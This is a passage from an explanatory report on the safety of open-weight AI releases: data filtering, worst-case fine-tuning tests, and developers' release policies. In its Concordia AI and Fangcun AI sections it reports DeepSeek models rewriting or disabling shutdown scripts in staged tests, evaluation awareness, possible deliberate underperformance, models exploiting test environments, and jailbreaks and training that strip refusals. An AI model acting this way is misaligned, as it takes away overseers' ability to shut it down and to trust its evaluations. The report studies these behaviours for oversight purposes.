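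Moonshot removed security-related data at both stages, kept the general programming tasks, and measured the difference. In its test, the model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers.

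The model solved 90.5% of the tasks without the filter and 81.0% with it. The filtered model failed twice as often but still did better than Kimi K3. Moonshot defends the release by comparing the model's abilities with those of other models. It said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier adds that Moonshot ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

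This argument about marginal risk is incomplete. A closed model with the same score is less useful to an attacker because its provider can still intervene.

The comparison is still more useful than most, because Moonshot published a result for the same kind of model with and without the safeguard. But it measures only the model as released, so it doesn't show how many of the missing 9.5 points an attacker could recover by fine-tuning. The protein experiments suggest that doing so might not take many resources.

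### Hy4

Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, followed on 4 November with Hy4. It restricted the model's cybersecurity training to defensive material. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reported that the company filtered out content on developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and penetration testing. The model still learned to find flaws in software and help fix them, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026).

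Tencent's security staff tested Hy4 and saw no sign that it increased the risk of attacks on software. They also found that it would not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. Tencent launched the model before releasing its weights, which it said would follow "in the coming days" along with safety documents (Tencent, 2026).

A good test result could mean that the filter worked, or that Hy4 would have been mediocre at hacking anyway. A comparison like Moonshot's would distinguish between these explanations. The filter probably also makes Hy4 less useful to defenders such as penetration testers and malware analysts, whose work involves the same techniques Tencent filtered out.

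Tencent drew its line between finding a flaw and exploiting it, but help with finding flaws also helps attackers. They must find a flaw before they can exploit it, so a model that points to the faulty code and explains the repair has done a good part of their work. They can use another model, or their own skill, for the rest. Maintainers often repair flaws slowly, as Project Glasswing showed, so a list of flaws can stay valuable to attackers for months.

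### Can dangerous skill be separated from general ability?

Developers who use any of these filters assume that they can remove a dangerous skill without making the model much worse at other things, and that the model won't work out the missing parts by itself. Many people in the field instead assume that dangerous abilities grow with general intelligence whatever the developer does. The evidence differs between biology and hacking.

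Thinking Machines argues that much of biology depends on particular findings, such as which reagent to use or under what conditions a procedure works. People established these in laboratories, and reasoning alone would not reveal most of them. A model learns them from particular documents, which a developer can withhold. *Deep Ignorance* supports this, since its models lost the targeted knowledge and kept everything else the researchers measured. The protein experiments also support it, because when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses, the model got worse mainly at those groups. This suggests that it could not learn about them from related viruses.

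But the same study found that training on non-viral proteins can restore part of the ability that filtering removed. The researchers trained a filtered model further on laboratory measurements of these proteins, which a filter against viruses would allow. Its predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The filter still made a difference, because an unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed ahead.

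Thinking Machines raises the possibility that a capable model could re-derive the information its developer filtered out. The experiments provide little evidence on this because their models are small and poor at reasoning. Casper and colleagues also note that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics. This is a drawback for developers, who would rather remove one dangerous technique than most of virology.

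Hacking looks harder to separate from ordinary programming. To write an exploit, a person has to read code closely, find a mistake, and work out which input would trigger it. A programmer who fixes bugs does almost the same. Hacking also involves some special tricks, but an attacker can test an idea on a computer within seconds, while a biologist may wait weeks for a result. A model that programs well can therefore discover by trial and error some of what its training data left out.

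Moonshot's figures fit this account. Removing the security data lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, so some of its skill depended on that data, but most of the skill remained and may have come from general programming. Another possible explanation is that K3.1 Pro, which was built from Kimi K3, kept what K3 had learned about security in pretraining. A model whose training data was filtered from the start might be much weaker at hacking. Until a developer trains one of that size and publishes the comparison, it will be unclear how much of the remaining 81% a better filter could remove.

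In the GRAM experiments, Roland and colleagues removed the cybersecurity module without much harm to the rest of the model, but this doesn't show that the model lost practical hacking skills. They measured how well it predicted the text of cybersecurity papers, and a model can be bad at that and still be good at finding bugs.

A developer that wants to publish a strong programming model should therefore expect it to be fairly strong at hacking too, even after filtering. The developer can still filter, which makes attacks somewhat less likely to succeed and takes little computing power. If the remaining skill is still too dangerous, the developer has to keep the weights private or publish a model that is weaker at programming.

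## How is a model tested before a release that cannot be undone?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can run a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it tries to misuse the model. The developer removes the model's refusals, trains it for a dangerous task, gives it good tools and measures what it can then do. If the model proves dangerous, that is a strong reason to keep the weights private. If the test finds little danger, that is weaker evidence that release is safe, because it shows only what one team achieved with the methods available at the time.

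### Testing the model a misuser would have

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Gemma and Llama 3, estimated harm by counting how often the model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. One of their tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and gave it more practice in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

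A misuser can change four things about a downloaded model, and a developer can reproduce each of them:

| Change | How the developer reproduces it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No provider-side safeguards | Run the weights without filters | Behaviour that the filters would have blocked |
| No refusals | Train a "helpful-only" version that complies with every request | Knowledge behind the refusals |
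| Extra training | Fine-tune the model on the dangerous subject | Skills the model lacked or used badly at release |
| Good tools | Add a web browser, a command line or repeated attempts | What the model can do as part of a larger system |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary before an open-weight release. It argues that developers must consider the whole range of versions other people could make, including merged and compressed ones, and that ordinary tests show only the minimum a misuser could obtain.

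These tests are reasonable even though most people who want to misuse a model don't know how to train one, because one skilled person can do the training and publish the result for everyone else, as the thousands of text models with disabled safeguards show.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and has a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They tested the larger gpt-oss model in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether its models could improve themselves, but the researchers did not test for this because gpt-oss was not close to the company's threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

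OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests reduced its refusals to nearly zero without making it worse at answering difficult science questions. The researchers then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on capture-the-flag hacking challenges with a command line. In these challenges, a player breaks into a purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI described the method only in outline and did not publish the altered weights.

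The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below that level too.

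In biology, the training raised many scores substantially. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a browser. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one test, scientists wrote out procedures from their own work that were not available online, so no model could have memorised them. Both the original and the altered gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models on that test.

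The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that required a series of steps, every model failed unless it had hints. Removing refusals made no difference because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands.

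A real attacker can also retry a failed attack. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, and published the weights.

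The evidence on the second question is less convincing. OpenAI's statement that other open-weight models came close on most tests refers to gpt-oss as released, without a browser. The altered version was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, but OpenAI had not given the other models the same training. Wallace and colleagues point out that the comparison therefore underestimates what the other models could do, so the real gap is probably smaller. They could have measured the gap by training at least one of those models in the same way.

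### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the lighter Inkling-Small on 30 July, according to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company previewed the smaller model first and planned to release its weights after testing.

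The company's own staff measured what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also sent direct requests for harmful content and watched how the models behaved when using tools. Finally, they paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The harmless requests matter because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

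Four outside organisations had access to Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make it break Thinking Machines' rules on general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in the weapons subjects.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was in a test.

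Handshake AI's work shows why a developer should also test the unaltered model. A teenager in distress will use a chatbot without modifying it, so its ordinary behaviour matters more than what an attacker could train it to do.

Thinking Machines then fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. These helpful-only versions gave no new help in either area and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling might make a harmful ability easier to use, for example because it accepts images and sound or is easy to customise. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models.

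This test was milder than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines reports training its models to comply, but not to become better at dangerous tasks. A milder test is easier to justify for a model that is clearly behind others that people can already download. The company says its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives the company's conclusions without the scores, so readers can't tell from it how far behind Inkling was.

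### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to assess the August version of its open-weight model V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says the consultancy designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, for a fee that did not depend on the results. DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings.

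The assessment appeared in late November, more than three months after the model's launch and too late to inform the decision to publish this version. Tencent, by contrast, had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test Hy4 before releasing it, as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the 84-page report: 16 of the model's abilities, 13 of its behaviour and 7 of its resistance to attack. The evaluations covered hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help someone find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

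The model's safeguards were weaker. When Concordia AI attacked them with adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes a request in response to the model's refusals, safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Turning on additional filters, or "guardrails", improved resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, but downloaded copies come without these filters.

*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes the shutdown test, in which the model worked in a simulated environment with a script that would switch it off when it finished a task. In one run, the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working. It rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them, according to figures that several news outlets reported and Concordia AI confirms.

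The figures therefore give the share of staged cases in which the model altered a file within its reach. They don't mean that V4 Pro resists shutdown in 40% of ordinary use, or that it could escape from a computer whose owner wants to turn it off. The same assessment found that the model had little ability to copy itself or act secretly for long. Faisal adds that Concordia AI's public summary doesn't give the number of cases, so the precision of the 40% figure is unclear. If it means 4 runs out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. If it means 400 out of 1,000, the range is 37% to 43%.

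How often a model resists shutdown also depends on its instructions. Fangcun AI tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, and found that it disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after being warned of imminent shutdown. The rate dropped to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun AI's researchers attribute the behaviour to a drive to finish the task. A business that runs such a model should instruct it to accept shutdown and keep the shutdown software where the model can't edit it.

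Concordia AI tested V4 Pro by sending requests through an API and reading the answers. It did not fine-tune the model, so its results don't show the worst that someone misusing it could obtain.

| | gpt-oss | Inkling and Inkling-Small | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | OpenAI, partly with SecureBio | Thinking Machines and four outside organisations | Concordia AI |
| Timing | Before release | Before release | Three months after launch |
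| Refusals | Removed by training | Removed by training | Attacked with jailbreaks |
| Training for dangerous tasks | Yes | None reported | None |
| Main conclusion | Small marginal risk | Unlikely to add material risk | Less dangerous ability than the leading models, but weak safeguards |

### What the tests can miss

OpenAI's researchers admit that they may not have reached the limit of what gpt-oss can do. Their training sets were fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also used simple tools. Others have made models better at hacking by using a program that tracks the work and divides it among several copies of a model. Gpt-oss often failed because it managed its time poorly, so better software around it might help more than further training in hacking.

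Someone can also misuse models in combination. An open-weight model without refusals could split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions and send them to a stronger hosted model that would refuse the project as a whole. Testing each model alone might not reveal the danger. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as a rough stand-in for this kind of misuse, but did not test gpt-oss and o3 together.

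Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Faisal reports signs of it in 80% of V4 Pro's shutdown runs without guardrails. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the test as a game and do things it would not do in real work. The 40% figure could therefore be too high or too low. Fangcun AI gives a similar warning about V4.1 Flash. A model that recognises a test of its abilities could also deliberately do badly, though training it to score as highly as possible, as OpenAI did, probably makes this less likely.

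Some testing errors make a model look more capable than it is. Concordia AI saw V4 Pro search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. OpenAI blocked websites with solutions to its hacking challenges to avoid inflated results.

The results also depend on which tests are chosen. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, evaluated the April version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with tests it had chosen in advance. The model did worse than DeepSeek's own results suggested on some tests that DeepSeek had not included in its report, including one of hacking. A developer may be tempted to choose tests that make its model look capable or, when measuring danger before publishing the weights, tests that make it look weak. Choosing the tests before seeing the results guards against both.

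No set of tests covers every harm. Most of OpenAI's biology questions were harmless substitutes for steps in making a weapon, and nobody knows exactly how a score on them relates to the chance of an attack. Other harms become apparent only when people start using a model. A test of Stable Diffusion before its August 2022 release could not have included DreamBooth, the method for imitating a particular person, because other researchers published it later.

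### How long does a good result last?

Published weights stay available, so a model that scores just below a danger threshold at release may score above it later, when someone finds a better way to train or use it.

A conclusion about marginal risk can also become outdated when the available alternatives change. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model because a hosted model already offers the same dangerous ability. If the hosted model's provider later adds a filter or shuts the model down, copies of the open-weight model become the easiest source of that ability. Marginal risk can also fall over time. People can now download much stronger models than gpt-oss, so its continued availability probably adds very little risk.

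A developer can allow for later improvements by requiring a safety margin. Let *S* be the model's score in the worst-case test and *T* the score at which it would become too dangerous to publish. Let *e* be an allowance for errors in the test and for attackers who are better than the testers, and *g* the amount by which new methods raise the score each year. The model stays below the threshold for *t* years if

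*S* + *e* + *g* × *t* < *T*

In an invented example, the threshold is 60, the model scores 45, the allowance is 7 and new methods add 4 points a year. The model reaches the threshold after (60 − 45 − 7) / 4 = 2 years. To stay below it for four years, the model would have to score under 60 − 7 − (4 × 4) = 37. Four years is not excessive, because many people still download models from 2022.

Better defences can raise the threshold. For example, if hospitals and power companies repair their software faster, a model needs more skill to harm them. But a developer should count on this only if the defences are already in place or somebody has firmly committed to providing them.

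Choosing the numbers is the hard part. OpenAI's study provides a little evidence about *e*. The other methods its researchers tried for hacking, such as training on a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four points. This suggests the researchers were not missing an easy improvement in 2025, but it is weak evidence about later years. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now requires a documented safety margin for its most capable models but relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers.

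Researchers could estimate *g* by testing old models with new methods. For example, they could fine-tune gpt-oss again every six months with the latest tools and record how much its scores rise. They wouldn't need OpenAI's permission, because the weights are public. A sharp rise would come too late to stop the release, but defenders would have a warning, and developers could see how large a margin the next model needs.

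## What rules do developers follow in deciding whether to publish weights?

Some developers refuse to publish the weights of a model that exceeds a stated level of danger. Others publish if the model adds little to what people can already get. Several large publishers appear to have no written rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined the first two approaches in a policy it published on 3 December 2026, but a news site found the document missing from the company's website the next day.

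### Absolute and relative rules

Either kind of rule needs a measure of danger, such as a model's score *m* in a worst-case fine-tuning test. An absolute rule sets a fixed limit *T*, and the developer publishes only if

*m* < *T*

A relative rule compares the model with the most dangerous alternative that people can already use, which scores *B*. The developer publishes only if the model adds no more than a small amount *d*:

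*m* ≤ *B* + *d*

A model can pass either rule and fail the other. Suppose *T* is 65 and *d* is 5. A model that scores 60 passes the absolute rule, but if the best alternative scores 50, it fails the relative rule because it adds 10 points. A model that scores 70 fails the absolute rule but passes the relative one if people can already download a model that scores 72.

Relative rules are easier to apply because a developer only has to run the same tests on two models. To set *T* for an absolute rule, a developer has to decide how much danger is too much and which test score corresponds to it, and nobody can do that with much confidence. But other companies' releases can't loosen an absolute rule.

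### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy summary runs to 12 pages. The company reaffirms in it that it will keep publishing weights, and presents the rules as a way to manage the risks without losing the benefits. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives a detailed account of the contents. The policy covers four areas of risk, which 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) and 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, explain:

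- Cyberattacks on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks, meaning help that makes a weapon easier to design, develop, obtain, release or use.
- Harmful manipulation, in which a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people, or sways decision-makers with great influence.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Warning signs include copying itself, seeking power, resisting changes to its goals and improving AI systems on its own.

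In each area, DeepSeek's staff ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, distinguishes a model that could deceive people but shows no tendency to do so from one that does it readily. DeepSeek approves hosted access and publication of the weights separately, so approval for one doesn't guarantee approval for the other. Before publishing weights, its staff must repeat the tests with the server's filters switched off.

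They then place the model at one of three levels in each area:

| Level | How the model compares in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
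| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

The frontier here means the leading closed models, which people can use only through their providers. At L2, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that still work after release, such as removing dangerous training data.

A model that is mediocre on average could still be the best available at chemistry, and an L3 result in that area alone would trigger the strictest conditions for its weights, because DeepSeek does not use a model's overall ranking to set the model's level.

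In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close the model comes to an outcome it treats as unacceptable. Its five red lines, which span the four areas, come from version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each specifies the setting in which a model runs, the source of the threat and the abilities that make the threat possible. The red lines are absolute limits, whereas L1 is a relative test. DeepSeek also promises not to release any model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. In that case it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

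Concordia AI found V4 Pro less capable than the best open-weight models in every area, which suggests a rating of L1 in each. Whether the model's tendency to rewrite its shutdown script would raise its level depends on whether DeepSeek compares risk or capability. 程 describes an L1 model as having lower risk than the strongest open-weight model, while 刘 describes it as having lower capability. If DeepSeek compares capability alone, a weak but badly behaved model could qualify for L1, and only the general promise about unacceptable risk would prevent its release.

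### Who decides, and what DeepSeek would publish

DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve the release of weights for any model at L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy also requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that manage releases. But the committee, which makes the final decision, consists of employees, some from teams that want the product to launch.

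With every release, DeepSeek would publish a model card, a document describing the model. In it, the company would confirm that it had assessed the model under the policy, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give its reasons for release. After release, DeepSeek would follow public reports and research about its models. If a safety measure worked less well than expected, the company would look for the cause and adjust the training data, the training method or its detection systems.

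According to 程, one safeguard on the list is that the licence and acceptable use terms cover the harms in the policy. This is puzzling because DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how they are used. DeepSeek would need a separate usage policy to cover those harms.

### Is the policy still in force?

On 4 December, 观察者网 found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's transparency page since the previous day. Its reporters worked from a copy that social media users had saved. As of 5 December, no other outlet appears to have confirmed the removal or reported an explanation from DeepSeek, and it is unclear whether the document has returned. ChinaTechNews described the policy as current that day without mentioning any removal.

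DeepSeek may have taken the document down to correct a mistake, to reconsider it or because it was published too early. The company may still apply the rules internally. But until it restores the document or explains the removal, outsiders can't count on these conditions applying to its next model.

### OpenAI, Meta and other publishers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is closer to an absolute rule. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in any of these areas, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework does not ban open weights at that level, but a model with High capability could hardly meet this requirement without provider-side safeguards, so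 it mattered that gpt-oss stayed below High in OpenAI's tests.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's framework defines High capability by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date keeps the standard from loosening each time someone releases a better model. However, the framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

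OpenAI also applied a relative test to gpt-oss, comparing it with other open-weight models. 刘 reports that in November 2026 OpenAI described its controls from training to deployment and disclosed that it had paused training internal models to meet its safety standards.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and works backwards to the steps that would cause them. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of these scenarios, Meta does not release it until it has reduced the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, it stops development. These prohibitions are fixed, but whether a model "uniquely" enables a scenario depends on what other tools can do, so a model might meet that test one year and not the next, after a competitor releases something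 similar.

Moonshot aimed not to extend the frontier of hacking ability with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This rule judges a model only against other models, and because those include closed models, it is much more permissive than DeepSeek's L1 test. A model could be far better at hacking than anything people can download and still pass, as long as some closed model was better. In DeepSeek's terms, Moonshot's rule would allow L1 and L2 models without a red-line analysis. Moonshot stated the rule for one release and one area of risk, so it may not apply it to later models.

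Thinking Machines, which has not yet set thresholds for more capable models, used a stricter comparison for Inkling, with existing open-weight models only.

Other large publishers seem to decide case by case. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy has been described as the first in China specifically for releasing open weights. If that is right, Alibaba, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai have published no comparable rule. Alibaba and Tencent have recently announced steps to limit the hacking abilities of their advanced models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Z.ai and the French company Mistral promised to publish danger thresholds by February 2025, but neither met the deadline.

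The gaps matter because one developer's decision to withhold weights doesn't stop others from publishing theirs. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the American national security think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of highly capable systems.

### How a relative rule can drift

By definition, an L1 model is weaker in each area than some existing open-weight model, so publishing it cannot raise the highest capability available in open-weight models. If every developer published only L1 models, that maximum would never rise.

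The capability available from published models rises because DeepSeek can also publish L2 models and other developers can publish whatever they like. It never falls, since nobody can recall published weights. The limit for L1 can therefore only rise, while the harm a given ability can do may stay the same.

In the invented scores below, one model scores 70 throughout the year on a hacking test, and DeepSeek's red line is 65.

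| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | Level of the model that scores 70 | Decision on its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 52 | 68 | L3 | Withhold, because it is above the red line |
| July | 61 | 80 | L2 | Withhold, if the analysis uses the same red line |
| December | 73 | 88 | L1 | Publish after the usual assessment |

Between July and December, another developer publishes a model that scores 73. DeepSeek's model is as good at hacking as it was in January, but it no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. The absolute part of the policy stops applying once open-weight models have crossed the red line. DeepSeek could still withhold the model by judging its remaining risk unacceptable, but the accounts of the policy include no specific test for that judgement at L1.

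Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a model could fall from L3 to L1 within a year. That drop would not show that society had become better at defending itself. Software makers might have fixed their products in the meantime, or they might have more flaws left to fix than before.

Drift can also happen when no developer is careless. Suppose three companies each follow a relative rule that lets a release add at most 5 points. Starting from 52, they publish models that score 57, 62 and 67. Each company has followed its own rule, but together they have crossed a red line at 65. A red-line analysis of the kind DeepSeek requires at L2 should stop the third release. Moonshot's rule would allow it as long as some closed model scored higher.

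The comparison can also miss harm from a release that stays below the maximum. A model that scores 70 and runs on a laptop might help more criminals than one that scores 73 and needs a rack of expensive GPUs. The weaker model might also be easier to customise, or work in a language that the stronger one handles badly. And if a test is accurate only to within 4 points, scores of 70 and 73 don't show which model is more dangerous.

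### Does it help to withhold what others already offer?

Supporters of relative rules can reply that withholding the model in December would prevent very little. Someone who wants to break into a company's network could download the model that scores 73 instead, while a hospital that needs to run a model on its own machines would lose a useful option. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek also weighs the benefits to defenders, who can run open-weight models locally and use them to build new safety tools.

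This argument is convincing for a single release in December. If 95% of the people who would misuse the new model would otherwise use the existing one just as effectively, withholding the new model prevents at most 5% of its misuse. The lost benefits could easily outweigh that reduction.

But the reply assumes the existing model is already public, so it doesn't excuse the developer that first published that model and raised the score from 61 to 73. It also becomes dangerous if companies apply it to future releases. A developer that expects a rival to publish a similar model in three months could argue that its own release changes nothing, and the rival could argue the same. DeepSeek's rule avoids this problem, at least as written, because it compares a candidate with models that are available at the time.

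When many developers publish weights, each release loosens the rules of every other developer that judges a model's risk relative to models already available. The least cautious developer can then set the standard for companies that would not have published first.

### Counting cumulative risk

A second reply is that developers can count the total risk as well as the risk the latest release adds. DeepSeek's policy requires each risk estimate to record the severity and likelihood of a harm, the uncertainty and its sources, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. None of the other rules described here appears to require the cumulative figure.

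Suppose that criminals carry out 100 serious break-ins a year with the help of open-weight models, and that each new release increases the number by 4%. After six releases there would be 100 × 1.04^6, or about 127. Each developer could truthfully call its contribution small, but the total would have risen by 27%. If the developers had agreed to limit the total increase to 20%, they could have published only the first four models.

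The calculation works only if everyone uses the same starting date. If developers reset the baseline after every release, they always find an increase of 4%. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem, but that comparison gets harder as fewer people remember how they worked without AI.

Recording cumulative risk does not limit it, however, and the accounts of DeepSeek's policy include no level of cumulative risk that would stop a release. It is also unclear from these accounts whether the figure would include other companies' models. A figure for DeepSeek's models alone could stay low while the risk from all companies' models rises quickly, but if the figure includes other companies' models, DeepSeek might have to withhold a model because of risks its competitors created.

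DeepSeek could reduce the drift by doing a red-line analysis at every level, including L1. The company might still publish a model above the line on the grounds that people already had something more dangerous, but it would have to record that the model crossed its own red line and explain why it was publishing it anyway. The committee and outside readers would then see how much the decision depended on other developers' releases. OpenAI's requirement to announce any lowering of its safeguards serves a similar purpose.

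### What outsiders would need to see

An outsider who wants to check a company's decision to release weights needs the version of its rule that applied on the release date. Companies revise these documents, and DeepSeek's may already have disappeared from its site. With a permanent archive of dated versions, outsiders could see whether a company followed its rule or changed it before the release.

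L1 decisions are the easiest to check after a release because the new model and the strongest earlier open-weight model are both available. Any well-equipped laboratory can run the same tests on them if it knows which models DeepSeek used for comparison in each area and how DeepSeek tested them. If DeepSeek's staff removed refusals only from the new model, it would look more dangerous relative to the older models than it is. Removing refusals only from the older models would make the new one look safer.

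Checking whether a model belongs at L2 or L3 is harder, because it requires a comparison with closed models. Providers can update or withdraw those models, so an outsider may be unable to repeat the test six months later. The developer should therefore publish the test date, the exact version of each closed model, and the scores. It should also report the uncertainty in the scores, since a difference of a few points can change the level.

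The safety margin is the crucial evidence for an L3 release, and 程 asks how DeepSeek will measure it. To check the margin, an outsider would need to know the red line, the model's score in the worst-case test, the allowance for error and the expected improvement from new methods. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek does not promise to publish these analyses. The promised model card could therefore show that an assessment took place without letting readers judge whether the margin was large enough.

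There is good reason to keep part of such an analysis secret, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would also help people who want to build one. DeepSeek could show the full analysis to an outside evaluator and publish the evaluator's conclusion. Concordia AI has the expertise, but it helped write the framework behind the red lines and has already done paid work for DeepSeek. An evaluator without those ties would provide a more independent check, particularly if it could disagree publicly without DeepSeek's permission.

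The public would also need to know about decisions not to publish. Outsiders see the models that passed but rarely learn whether a committee has ever refused one. A yearly count of how many models the committee approved, delayed or rejected at each level would reveal little that an attacker could use. If the committee approved every L3 model, readers would have reason to doubt that its conditions were strict.

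Liu questions whether companies in such a competitive industry will keep self-imposed promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The most informative case would be a company that followed its own rule at a commercial loss, for example by keeping private the weights of a finished model that customers wanted and competitors could not match.

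## What does the law require of a developer that publishes weights?

As of December 2026, no general rule in the European Union, the United States or China requires a developer to keep dangerous weights private. The EU comes closest, because developers of models in its highest-risk class must reduce the risks as well as report them, and a regulator can order a model off the market. The United States relies mostly on disclosure and voluntary promises. China supports open release, though scholars there have proposed limits on the most capable models.

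### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company or group that developed it and first offers it in the EU. Uploading the weights to a public hub counts as offering the model, wherever the developer is based, and does not make the hub the provider.

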